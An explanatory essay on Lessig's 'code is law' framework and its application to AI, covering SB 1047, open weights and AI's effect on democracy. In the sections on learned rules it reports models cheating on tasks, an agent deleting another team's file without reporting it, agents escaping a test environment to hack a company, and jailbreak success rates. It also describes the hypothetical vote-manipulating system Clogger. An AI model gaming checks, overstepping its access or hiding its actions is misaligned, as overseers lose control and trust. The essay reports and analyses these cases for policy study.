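# Lawrence Lessig's "Code Is Law" and the Governance of AI

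## What does "code is law" claim?

"Code is law" is the thesis that the design of software constrains people in much the way that statutes do, so those who write software, and the companies and governments that direct them, hold a power resembling a lawmaker's. Its best-known advocate, Lawrence Lessig, a constitutional lawyer who teaches at Harvard Law School, presented it to general readers in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. How far the thesis applies to today's AI systems is debatable, because they get their behaviour from training rather than from rules that a programmer writes out.

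Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, the book's revised edition, traces the slogan to William Mitchell, who had called code the "law" of cyberspace, and to the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg, who had written of a "Lex Informatica". The book used the idea to argue against a view then common among internet enthusiasts, that governments could not regulate life online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had told the world's governments: "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Barlow's side went beyond the ordinary libertarian objection to regulation and held that it was impossible. They argued that users were anonymous and scattered across jurisdictions, so any laws that legislatures passed would have no real effect.

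Lessig thought this view mistook one version of the network for the nature of networks. The internet of the mid-1990s hid who its users were and where they lived because engineers had built it that way, and they could change the design. He expected businesses to pay for the change, since sellers want to know who they are dealing with, and governments to encourage it. He argued that cyberspace, left to itself, would become "a perfect tool of control".

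### Four constraints on a smoker

The framework behind the slogan is a little older than the book. Lessig (1998), in *The New Chicago School*, offered it as a way to join economists' accounts of regulation to accounts based on social norms. It starts from the person on the receiving end and asks what stands in that person's way. Lessig's answer is four kinds of constraint, which he calls modalities:

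- Law commands, and threatens punishment by the state after a breach.
- Social norms also punish afterwards, but a community does the punishing, through disapproval or exclusion.
- Markets constrain through price and supply.
- Architecture is the built or technical features of a place or system that make some actions possible, costly or impossible. In software, the architecture is the code.

Lessig illustrates the four constraints with smoking. When he wrote, American law banned smoking on aircraft and the sale of cigarettes to anyone under 18. But police rarely bothered smokers, and norms constrained them more. Smokers were expected to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, but not at a picnic. The market constrains smokers through price, and a wider range of brands and qualities loosens that constraint. The last constraint is how the cigarette is made. A strong smell limits where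 people can smoke it, a smokeless product can be used almost anywhere, and added nicotine makes it addictive.

The total regulation of smoking is the sum of the four constraints, and a change in one can strengthen or undo another. Lessig uses "regulation" very broadly because he wants to compare tools that lawyers usually treat separately. The word covers the smell of tobacco, which nobody designed as a rule, and nicotine, which makes it harder to stop smoking, while the other constraints mostly make it harder to smoke.

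### How architecture differs from the other three

Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, whereas architecture constrains them when they try to act, or before. As Lessig put it in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". Markets do this too, because someone who can't pay for a ticket doesn't get one. Timing alone therefore doesn't distinguish architecture from the other constraints.

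Architecture also needs no human enforcer. In Lessig's example, a bookshop could in principle charge one price to a customer who promises to read a book once and another to a customer who wants to read it a hundred times, but it would have to send a police officer home with each copy to enforce the promise. Software can count the readings automatically. Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox PARC, had already described "trusted systems" that would let a publisher charge separately for reading, copying, lending and quoting.

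When code replaces the officer, it can also remove a legal defence. Copyright law lets people quote or parody a work without permission by giving them a defence if the owner sues. A trusted system blocks the copying before there can be a lawsuit, so nobody judges whether that particular copy was fair.

People who meet a limit in software also often don't realise that somebody chose it. Lessig gives the example of America Online, then a large internet service, which allowed no more than 23 people in a chat room. Users were likely to assume the limit was technical, though the company could as easily have chosen 230.

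### Indirect regulation, and who answers for it

A government can use law on people directly, or it can use law to change one of the other three constraints and let that constraint do the work. The second course is indirect regulation. Lessig illustrates it with seat belts. If a government wants more drivers to wear them, it can

- make wearing one a legal duty, which is direct regulation;
- pay for a publicity campaign that attaches a stigma to drivers who don't (law changing norms);
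- subsidise insurers to offer belt-wearers a discount (law changing the market);
- require carmakers to fit automatic belts, or an ignition that locks until the belt is fastened (law changing architecture).

Each way of regulating behavior has some effect and imposes some burden, and the least burdensome is not always the harshest. To stop thefts of car radios, a legislature could threaten life imprisonment. Manufacturers could instead program each radio to work in only one car, which might stop as many thefts without a barbaric sentence. Lessig has no general objection to regulation by design.

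Lessig worries about accountability. Voters who dislike a law know whom to blame for it, but when a government gets the same result through some other structure, they may not know that it has done anything. His main example doesn't involve computers. The Reagan administration wanted fewer abortions, and it ordered doctors in family planning clinics that took federal money not to discuss abortion as a method of family planning. A patient would have known that a message on a poster came from the government, but she would take the same message from a doctor as medical opinion. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rust v. Sullivan*.

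Segregation changed in a similar way. After the Supreme Court ended racial covenants in property deeds in 1948, local governments kept neighbourhoods apart with zoning, railway tracks and highways that were hard to cross. People then described the result as residents' own choice.

A speed bump is also indirect regulation, but its purpose is obvious. So Lessig asks for something fairly narrow, that a state should not hide its purpose when it could act openly. He asks much the same of companies. In *The Code Is the Law*, a magazine column, Lessig (1999) wrote of the makers of closed software: "Let them publish their regulations, so the regulated can choose." This demand is weaker than it looks, because disclosure helps users much less when they have no alternative to switch to.

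### Regulability and open code

Lessig uses "regulability" to mean how far a government can regulate behaviour within a given architecture. The law can increase it. In the 1990s Congress passed two statutes to keep pornography from children online, and courts blocked both. The difficulty was architectural because, unlike a shopkeeper, a website operator cannot see that a customer is a child.

Lessig sketched another statute, which would require browser makers to add a "kids-mode" that parents could switch on. The browser would then signal that its user was a minor, and websites would have to withhold adult material. Two companies made 90% of browsers, so the government could easily find whom to regulate. The alternative was to have adults carry digital certificates of their age. That would also work, but certificates tend to include more than age, and once people carried proof of citizenship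 or residence, governments could use it to impose many other rules. When two designs both do the job, Lessig prefers the one that makes less further control possible.

Lessig calls the statutes that Congress passes "East Coast Code", after Washington, and the software that companies write "West Coast Code", after Silicon Valley. The book's political argument is about the growing power of East Coast Code over West Coast Code. Officials had little control over the volunteers and university researchers who first wrote the internet's software. Companies are easier to regulate because they have offices, assets and shareholders. US export controls on encryption, for example, held back the software that most people would have used, because Netscape and IBM were not going to sell products that broke the rules. Technologists used to call these controls absurd because software crosses borders so easily,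 and Lessig grants that anyone who wanted the encryption software could get it.

Open code weakens that hold. Lessig uses "open code" to mean software whose workings a knowledgeable person can inspect; in the cases that matter here, others may also alter it and pass it on. As an example, he says that in 1996 France asked Netscape to weaken the protocol that secured online purchases so that French authorities could read the traffic. If Netscape had agreed and its browser had been open, other programmers could have replaced the weakened part, and users would have chosen their version because people seldom want to be spied on. With closed code, customers get whatever the company and the government agree on. The example is partly a thought experiment, since Netscape did not publish its browser's source code until 1998.

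Lessig argued that open code is harder for governments to regulate than closed code, and he hedged this claim more than people who cite it tend to. Most users cannot rewrite even an open browser. The check on government comes from a community of developers who have the skill and legal freedom to do so, and that community will remove spyware but probably leave a spam filter alone. Severe enough penalties would still produce some compliance, as would hardware that runs only certified programs, or code burned into chips, which nobody can modify even if they can read it. Lessig also did not want a network beyond the reach of government, because he thought some values needed government to protect them.

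### Three objections

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Courts decide cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a course collecting those cases would be shallow and that students do better to learn the general rules of property, contract and tort. The published talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), also doubts that judges were competent to fit law to new technology, since they still could not agree on when a researcher may photocopy an article, even though photocopiers were old technology.

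Lessig replied that studying cyberspace helps explain regulation everywhere, because it makes plain a trade-off between law and design that lawyers had overlooked offline. That meets Easterbrook's test that a specialised subject should illuminate the whole of law. But Lessig also concedes much to Easterbrook, because his best evidence on hidden regulation comes from clinics and highways, and the principles he draws, openness and narrow tailoring, apply generally. His argument therefore supports studying software as a regulator more strongly than it supports a separate body of doctrine.

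In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, David Post (2000), a law professor with libertarian sympathies, praised Lessig's account of how code regulates but rejected the political conclusions Lessig drew from it. The two had already disagreed about junk email. Private groups kept blacklists of internet providers that they thought were helping spammers, and other providers used the lists to discard mail. In 1998 one list cut off mail from MIT to Hewlett-Packard, and MIT was preparing to retaliate when the list's own network provider shut the list down. Lessig considered the blacklists vigilantism, while Post saw people solving a problem without waiting for a government.

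Post disputes two premises. One is that commerce pushes software towards a single, controlling design. If many designs compete, a bookseller who forbids browsing will lose customers to one who allows it. The other is that people must choose among values collectively. The English language is full of built-in values, Post argues, and it shapes social life as deeply as any protocol, yet nobody wants the government to plan it. Countless individual decisions shape it, and it does well that way. He also complains that Lessig calls for collective power over the network without saying what would limit that power.

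Lessig did not answer the review point by point, and he writes in the preface to the 2006 edition that he resisted the temptation to rewrite the book as a response to critics. He gives the same general answer to libertarians in both texts. Following John Stuart Mill, he holds that liberty has had different enemies at different times, and that private power can be one of them. He adds that self-regulation is also political, because the interests that gain most from a design will pay for it. He therefore expected online privacy to lose out to advertisers and retailers without help from the law. In his view, the choice was always about the mix between anarchy and totalitarianism.

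The browser figures favour Lessig on the first premise, at least for that market at that time. The comparison with English also leaves out ownership, since America Online could change its chat rooms for all its members, while no one can change English overnight for all its speakers. But Post's complaint about limits on collective power is justified. Lessig wrote of American government that "Nothing important should be trusted to its control, even though everything important is." He had shown why somebody should check the code writers, but he had no institution to recommend for the job.

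Another critic, Mayer-Schönberger (2008), thinks Lessig relies too much on markets. In his view, Lessig treats social problems as a matter of individual market choices and therefore overrates transparency. He also faults Lessig for describing technology as shaping society while society hardly shapes technology.

Julie Cohen (2021), a law professor at Georgetown, takes the criticism further in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*. She calls the four modalities a "simple, flat taxonomy" and prefers Reidenberg's work, which asked how public authorities could get involved in the processes that produce technical standards. "Flat" is a little unfair to Lessig, who did say that each modality shapes the others and that their interaction defies simple description. Cohen's larger point is harder to answer. Lessig pictures law as a regulator that stands outside technology and chooses among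 tools, but Cohen argues that information technology has been reshaping the regulator itself. Companies now settle small consumer disputes through private systems that produce no citable rulings. Agencies that oversee data-driven industries rely more on guidance, negotiated decrees and outside auditors, and less on formal rules. A legislature that chooses law from among the four modalities may find that law itself has changed, which Lessig's diagram doesn't account for.

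### The cryptocurrency misreading

The slogan has acquired a different meaning among cryptocurrency users. Programs on a blockchain, known as smart contracts, move money automatically when their conditions are met, and it may be impossible to reverse a payment. Some users conclude that whatever the code permits is lawful, so a person who drains a fund through a flaw in its program has broken no rules.

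Lessig claimed that code constrains people as law does, but he never claimed that it settles what they have a right to do. He said code is like a contract in the way a lion is like a cat, and a parent would be foolish to let a child play with a lion. Before enforcing a contract, a court can ask whether there was a mistake, whether performance has become impossible, and whether public policy forbids the terms. Code can impose a forfeiture that a court would refuse. Where software displaces public values in this way, Lessig wanted the law to restore them.

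Preston Byrne, a technology lawyer who works with cryptocurrency businesses, dislikes Lessig's phrase but reaches a similar result. Byrne argues in *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law* (2023) that a server's owner exercises private discretion under the law, much like a householder who throws out a trespasser, and that neither makes law by doing so. Smart contracts are harder for courts to reach, but they create new facts that courts then have to judge. Late in 2023 a French court excused the people who had taken funds from the protocol Platypus Finance, while American prosecutors treated what Byrne regards as the same conduct, against the protocol Mango Markets, as a federal felony. The code had allowed the transfer in both cases, but lawyers still had to argue about whether it was a crime.

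## How does the framework apply to AI models, and where does it fail to fit?

AI models are software, and all four of Lessig's modalities affect the people who use them. Lessig has seldom used his 1999 vocabulary when writing about AI, so readers have to apply it to AI themselves.

Architecture takes the most work, because an AI system has several layers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide it into computing power, data, source code, model weights and system prompts. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words. From the user's side, five features matter:

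- the training data, since a model that has seen little about a subject tends to be worse at it;
- trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon;
- the developer's instructions, which take minutes to rewrite, while retraining takes much longer;
- the interface, which can cap the number of messages, ask for proof of age or filter an answer before the user sees it;
- whether the developer releases the weights.

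Releasing the weights weakens the other constraints. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the developer's instructions, build another interface and train it to refuse less.

Markets determine who can build a frontier model. Training one costs so much that only a few companies do it, and because there are so few, they are easy to find and regulate, as browser makers were in the 1990s.

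A law can come to cover a new technology without anyone deciding that it should. In *Zombie Copyright*, Lessig (2026) describes how this happened with the internet. In 1976 Congress made copyright automatic, so authors no longer had to register their works or mark them with a notice. Congress had commercial publishers in mind, and the change hardly affected ordinary people. Twenty years later, emailing a photograph to a friend made several copies of it, and the same statute covered practically everyone. In the framework's terms, which are not the essay's, a change in architecture widened the reach of a law. In the essay's subtitle, Lessig complains that copyright has now met "yet another technology it does not grok". Training an AI model also involves copying huge numbers of works, so the 1976 default is again the starting point for a question Congress never considered.

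Norms constrain users, who risk ridicule if they publish AI-written text. Lessig (2026), in *Against AI-shaming*, objects to the ridicule, although he doesn't write with AI himself. He says important people have always had staff to write for them and nobody minds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*. If ordinary people deserve shame for using AI, he argues, so do the powerful for using staff. Dash (2026), in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, sympathises with AI's critics but doubts that shame will stop the companies, which have far more money than their opponents. If both are right, the norm burdens users but barely affects developers.

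### A worked example: California's SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, shows how law can work through a model's design. Lessig and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed a letter endorsing it. The letter warned that AI could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons within years rather than decades (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

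In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, an article for *The Nation*, Lessig (2024) describes what the bill required. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and existing models fine-tuned, or trained further, for at least $10 million. Their developers had to adopt and follow safety protocols against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing more than $500 million in damage, or comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight. Developers would write the protocols themselves, taking industry practice into account, and had to be able to shut their models down.

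The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over violations (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). It would also have protected whistleblowers.

One can read SB 1047 as indirect regulation, with law acting through architecture, though Lessig doesn't use the framework's terms in the article. The shutdown duty fits best, since it resembles an order to carmakers to install automatic seat belts. The protocols fit less well because Lessig's imagined statute on browsers would have required companies to build a particular feature, whereas SB 1047 let them design their own safeguards and provided for checks on whether they followed their plans. Lessig considered this a merit because he did not want officials to specify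 technical procedures. The bill also meets his old demand that governments regulate openly, since anyone could read what California wanted and why.

Several members of Congress wrote against the bill, and Lessig spent much of the article answering them. They said the bill forced companies to follow voluntary guidance that did not yet exist. Lessig replied that companies only had to consider such guidance, and that NIST, the federal standards institute, had begun to publish some. The members also said the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Lessig compared this to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods, and he noted that California had introduced more than 50 other AI bills that year. Finally, they said there was little evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. He answered that the bill was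 meant to prevent them, and that the companies themselves said their models might soon pose such risks.

The members also warned that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that build on open models, since no entrepreneur wants a product that somebody else can turn off. Lessig replied that the bill required only that developers be able to shut down models still under their control, not that they actually do so. He compared this to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid. The comparison is a little generous, because a circuit breaker trips automatically when the current is too high, while somebody at the company would have to decide to stop a model.

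The dispute over liability is closer. The members said the bill would hold the original developer responsible for other people's misuse of an open model. Lessig called this "wrong" because the bill created no liability merely for downstream misuse. It required reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Tort law already requires reasonable care of everybody, and a software licence cannot waive that duty towards strangers. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, supports Lessig on the law. He traces the argument for exempting open-source developers back to a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits.

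But the duty Lessig quotes also applied to "covered model derivatives", so it extended to what other people made from the model. In the discussion with his colleagues, Rozenshtein said he had read the bill as effectively banning advanced open models. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, noted that the drafters had exempted open models from the kill switch, but he still could not see how open models that were much more capable would comply. The critics have the stronger argument here, because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot stop others from removing the safeguards. If the model is dangerous enough, reasonable care may mean not publishing it.

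Ball also complained that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a technology changing this fast. He thought late amendments helped somewhat by making companies publish their safety plans, so that a court could compare a company's plan with those of its competitors.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to selecting models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. Lessig had praised the same thresholds for sparing almost everyone. Extending the bill to smaller models to meet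 Newsom's first objection would have burdened many more developers. The following year California enacted a lighter law, SB 53.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

America Online's chat-room limit was a number in a program. It applied every time, and the company could look it up or change it. A model's refusals don't come from a line of code like that. Developers train the model on examples and reward the answers they want, which adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that the core of a model is its weights, not its code. Nobody can read the weights to find out what the model will refuse. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so a request the model refuses once may succeed on the next try.

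Written instructions have a similar weakness. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and told them, in increasingly stern terms, not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating under the sternest wording, and four cheated more under some of the warnings.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, which measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage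 deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

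A constraint that usually holds, but not always, still works as architecture for people who use a model, because architecture in Lessig's sense only has to make an action harder. A door lock is architecture even though some people can pick it.

Gray Swan has tested how well refusals work as such a lock. When testers used known tricks to get help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts against the first model (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51) and in 12 against the second. In practice, skill matters more than persistence. In Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, but they averaged more than 130 successes each. Refusals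 therefore regulate most users but do much less against a skilled attacker, which is a serious gap when a single success could kill many people.

The cheating figures differ because they involve constraints on the agent, whereas Lessig's modalities describe constraints on people. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) call guidance normative only while it remains practicable to disobey. Control by code makes disobedience impossible or unfeasibly difficult, as when a golf cart's GPS keeps it on the path. By that test, a trained disposition not to delete a colleague's files works like a norm, while a file system that denies permission to delete them works like architecture.

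A company that wants a firm constraint on an agent should therefore put the constraint outside the model, though even this can fail. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Lessig's remedy for hidden regulation was to make companies publish their code's rules. This remedy is also weaker when a model learns its rules. A developer can publish its instructions to the model and its policy on refusals, but only repeated testing shows how often the model follows them.

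### Open code and open weights

In 1999 Lessig valued open code as a check on government, because programmers could remove features the state had demanded. In July 2024 he argued in *The Economist* that the same freedom should have limits for AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024), he thinks people who extend open-source principles to AI may be oversimplifying the similarities between AI and other software. People must balance what they can learn from a model's weights against the risk of misuse, and "At some point, that risk is clearly too great."

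Lessig was blunter in an interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He said releasing a model's weights was like giving away a bomb with no sure way to defuse it. He called the comparison with open-source software "obviously fallacious", arguing that nobody proposed to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear weapons. But he did not think the models of the time posed a significant risk, and he accepted that developing countries might have no other access to AI.

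There are better reasons to treat weights differently from code than the bomb analogy, which is too strong for a technology with so many ordinary uses. Programmers can read open code to see what it does, but they cannot do this with weights. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, adds that an open-weight release contains the output of the training process, not the whole process, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. The 1999 argument also depended on what most users would choose, since a repaired browser protects the public once most people switch to it. With a dangerous model, one person removing the safeguards may be enough to put the public at risk.

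That last point also counts against Lessig's position. American export controls on encryption worked, to the extent they did, by restricting the software most people used. Limiting American open-weight models would not stop a determined few from downloading a Chinese one. China produces the best open-weight models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

Supporters of open release make this argument too. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, they argue that criminals will get open models regardless, and that everyone else can use them for defence. More than a hundred companies have backed an open letter supporting open release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, the analogy Lessig rejects.

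Lessig told Transformer that he might stop worrying if chips had kill switches for dangerous models and if developers could make safeguards impossible to remove. In *Code* he had described restrictive hardware as a way for governments to regain control over open software. He never wanted a network beyond the reach of government, so his position has changed less than this suggests, though he has changed his mind about which danger is greater.

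### Is the AI stack a constitution?

The political scientist Allison Stanger argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that a few companies are writing the rules under which citizens will read, deliberate and decide, and that the public has no say in them. The same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can revise the terms of access at any time. Users cannot take their history with one system to a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 selected partners. Stanger allows that this may have been responsible, but a private company made the decision alone.

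Stanger doesn't mention Lessig, though he too had used "constitution" in *Code* for an architecture that structures and limits power. She distrusts oversight that companies set up for themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. She wants a different architecture with four features:

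- users must prove who and where they are to reach the most dangerous capabilities;
- operators can prove what their machines are running without reading what users do;
- local institutions, such as public libraries, run connected systems of their own;
- users can move their accumulated history between providers.

The strongest reply is that these companies' rules are subject to ordinary law, whereas a constitution stands above it. Ződi and Bódig, who were not writing about Stanger, deny that code is on course to supersede law. They see a shifting balance between ways of controlling behaviour, in which states still legislate. Taiwan, Stanger's model, made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements within months of consulting its citizens. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and an elected governor vetoed it. On this view, the companies have so much freedom because governments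 chose to allow it. Unlike people living under a constitution, users can also switch to a rival or run an open-weight model at home.

Stanger has an answer to part of this. The Trump administration's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to some models, but the benchmarking process is classified. A state can therefore be involved without the public having any say. She is also right that leaving is hard for someone who has to abandon months of accumulated history. The word "constitution" still overstates her case, because a legislature could pass an ordinary statute requiring companies to make that history portable.

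Stanger's first proposal, an identity check, has the drawback that Lessig saw in digital certificates of age, because governments could use proof of identity for many other purposes. She compares the check to a driver's licence and would limit it to the most dangerous capabilities. Whoever runs the system would decide which capabilities those are, and could add to the list later.

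## What does Lessig think AI does to democracy, and what does he propose?

Lessig thinks democracies were already unable to control their corporations and that AI makes this worse. He doubts that regulating the media will help much, partly because American free-speech law forbids most of the obvious rules. He would rather move some public decisions into settings that AI can't easily reach.

### Analog and digital AI

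In *Why Can’t We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?* (2024), Lessig told the journalist John Battelle that "analog AI" existed long before computers. He means institutions that people set up with an objective and that adjust their behaviour to achieve it. A democracy's objective is the public good, and a corporation's is profit. He says digital AI does the same thing far more efficiently.

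Lessig thinks that when corporations and democracy conflict in America, the corporations usually win, because they help pay for elections. People tend to assume the opposite, because the state has guns and prisons. Corporations can't get every law they want, but they can stop the government from doing almost anything. His evidence is climate change, where the response has been only a small part of what is needed despite 40 years of good data. The AI industry's lobbying against SB 1047 later that year fits this pattern, although the legislature passed the bill.

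The analogy suits corporations better than democracies. A company can measure its profit, but citizens disagree about what the public good is, and much of politics is argument about it.

Lessig traces the trouble with social media to the internet's reliance on advertising. In the 1990s many people expected readers to pay a fraction of a cent for each thing they read, but each payment cost more to process than it was worth. Advertising avoided this problem because advertisers paid for readers' attention. Their money went to engagement, meaning whatever kept people on a site and brought them back. Newspapers had hoped that the best writing would attract the best advertisements. Lessig compares the platforms to makers of processed food, who don't set out to make anyone ill but find that their most addictive products are the most harmful.

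He also cites documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in 2021. Engineers had proposed ways to make the platform safer, and managers vetoed them. He concludes from this that the pressure to change has to come from government.

In Lessig's account, AI affects democracy by selecting what each person sees. He borrows a point from Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, that AI can control people as soon as it can exploit their weaknesses. This is much easier than surpassing human strengths, which is the milestone people watch for.

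How much damage the feeds do is uncertain. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, mention research finding that people see extreme material mostly because they look for it, and that recommendation algorithms have a limited effect on opinion. Nilay Patel of The Verge raised another objection in a 2023 interview with Lessig, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig on why AI and TikTok…*. He said anger is an easy way to hold an audience, but Taylor Swift does it better by making people feel good. Lessig answered that she had built her audience over a long time, while platforms look at engagement week by week.

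Lessig suggested an engagement tax to Battelle. A platform would pay nothing for a customer who stayed an hour, perhaps a dollar for one who stayed two, and steeply more after that, until it wanted the customer to leave. In terms of the four modalities, this is law using the market to change architecture, because companies would redesign their feeds to avoid the tax. Lessig talks about *Code* in the same interview but doesn't make that connection. When Battelle asked for one regulation that would deal with AI, Lessig said he didn't think there was one.

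### Clogger

Recommendation systems are designed to keep people watching. In 2023, Lessig and the Harvard political scientist Archon Fung imagined a system designed to change people's votes. They called it Clogger in an essay that Scientific American reprinted as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. A campaign would buy Clogger's services and give it the single objective of maximising the candidate's chance of winning.

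Clogger would go beyond existing political advertising in three ways. First, a language model would write separate messages for each voter, whereas campaigns now place fairly few advertisements. Second, it would improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, gets feedback on how well it worked and adjusts. Third, it would keep up a conversation with each voter throughout the campaign, using each reply to decide what to send next.

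Because Clogger only has to win votes, its messages needn't be about politics. It might send the other side's supporters so many messages about sport that they miss the political news. It might time advertisements for incontinence products to appear alongside the opponent's messages, or make it look as if a voter's friends and family all supported its candidate. It could also make false statements if they won votes. Because nobody can see inside the system, nobody would know which tactics it was using.

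Fung and Lessig expect rivals to copy Clogger. If the Republicans had it, the Democrats would need a "Dogger", and neither side could safely give up its machine while the other kept one. Consultants might think they had a professional duty to use one. The election would then go to whichever side had the better machine. There would still be speeches and voting, but people's votes would have little to do with the parties' policies, so the winner couldn't claim a mandate for its policies. A president might also keep using the machine in office and do whatever it predicted would bring re-election.

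That last part of the argument holds only if one machine is clearly more persuasive than the other. If the two were about equally persuasive, their effects might largely cancel out, and the election could still depend on the economy or the candidates. Fung and Lessig also acknowledge that campaigns have targeted individual voters since the early 2000s, so the question is how much more an AI could do.

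### What the experiments found

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested parts of this. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by offering facts and evidence, though some of their claims were wrong.

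In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive through experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

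These results support Clogger's second step, since models get better at persuasion when trained for it. They also support the worry about truth. They give little support to the first step, tailoring messages to each voter, which Fung and Lessig treated as one of the main dangers. Neither study tested the underhand tactics, such as burying political news under sports content.

Persuasion would also be harder in a real campaign. The participants in the experiments had agreed to have a conversation, while a campaign has to get people's attention first and compete with messages from the other side. Most people whose support shifts a little still vote as they would have, so a four-point shift on a scale of support isn't the same as a four-point swing in votes. AI persuasion could plausibly decide a close election, but the experiments don't show that it could win an ordinary one regardless of the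 candidate.

### The First Amendment and machine speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops government from restricting most speech, including most lies about politics. Lessig's favourite example is an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan. TikTok, then under Chinese ownership, could promote Americans who thought Taiwan deserved it and hide those who were outraged. Every post would still be an American's real opinion. In a conversation transcribed on archive.tw, Lessig calls this "tuned speech" and says most American lawyers think the First Amendment protects the algorithms that produce it, because choosing what to publish is editorial judgement.

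Lessig thinks it is wrong to compare platforms to editors. The editors of the *New York Times* choose articles according to their values and their understanding of the world, but nobody at a platform decides that a particular user should doubt vaccines. He gives an example from 2017, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook was offering advertisers a category called "Jew haters". Facebook replied that an algorithm, not an employee, had created the category, and Lessig accepts this.

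Lessig (2021) had already gone further in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, arguing that courts should not extend the Amendment to "replicant" speech, meaning speech from sufficiently sophisticated machines. The reason given in the Clogger essay is that a nation might choose to give machines rights, but it should decide this in light of present problems rather than assume that James Madison settled it in 1789.

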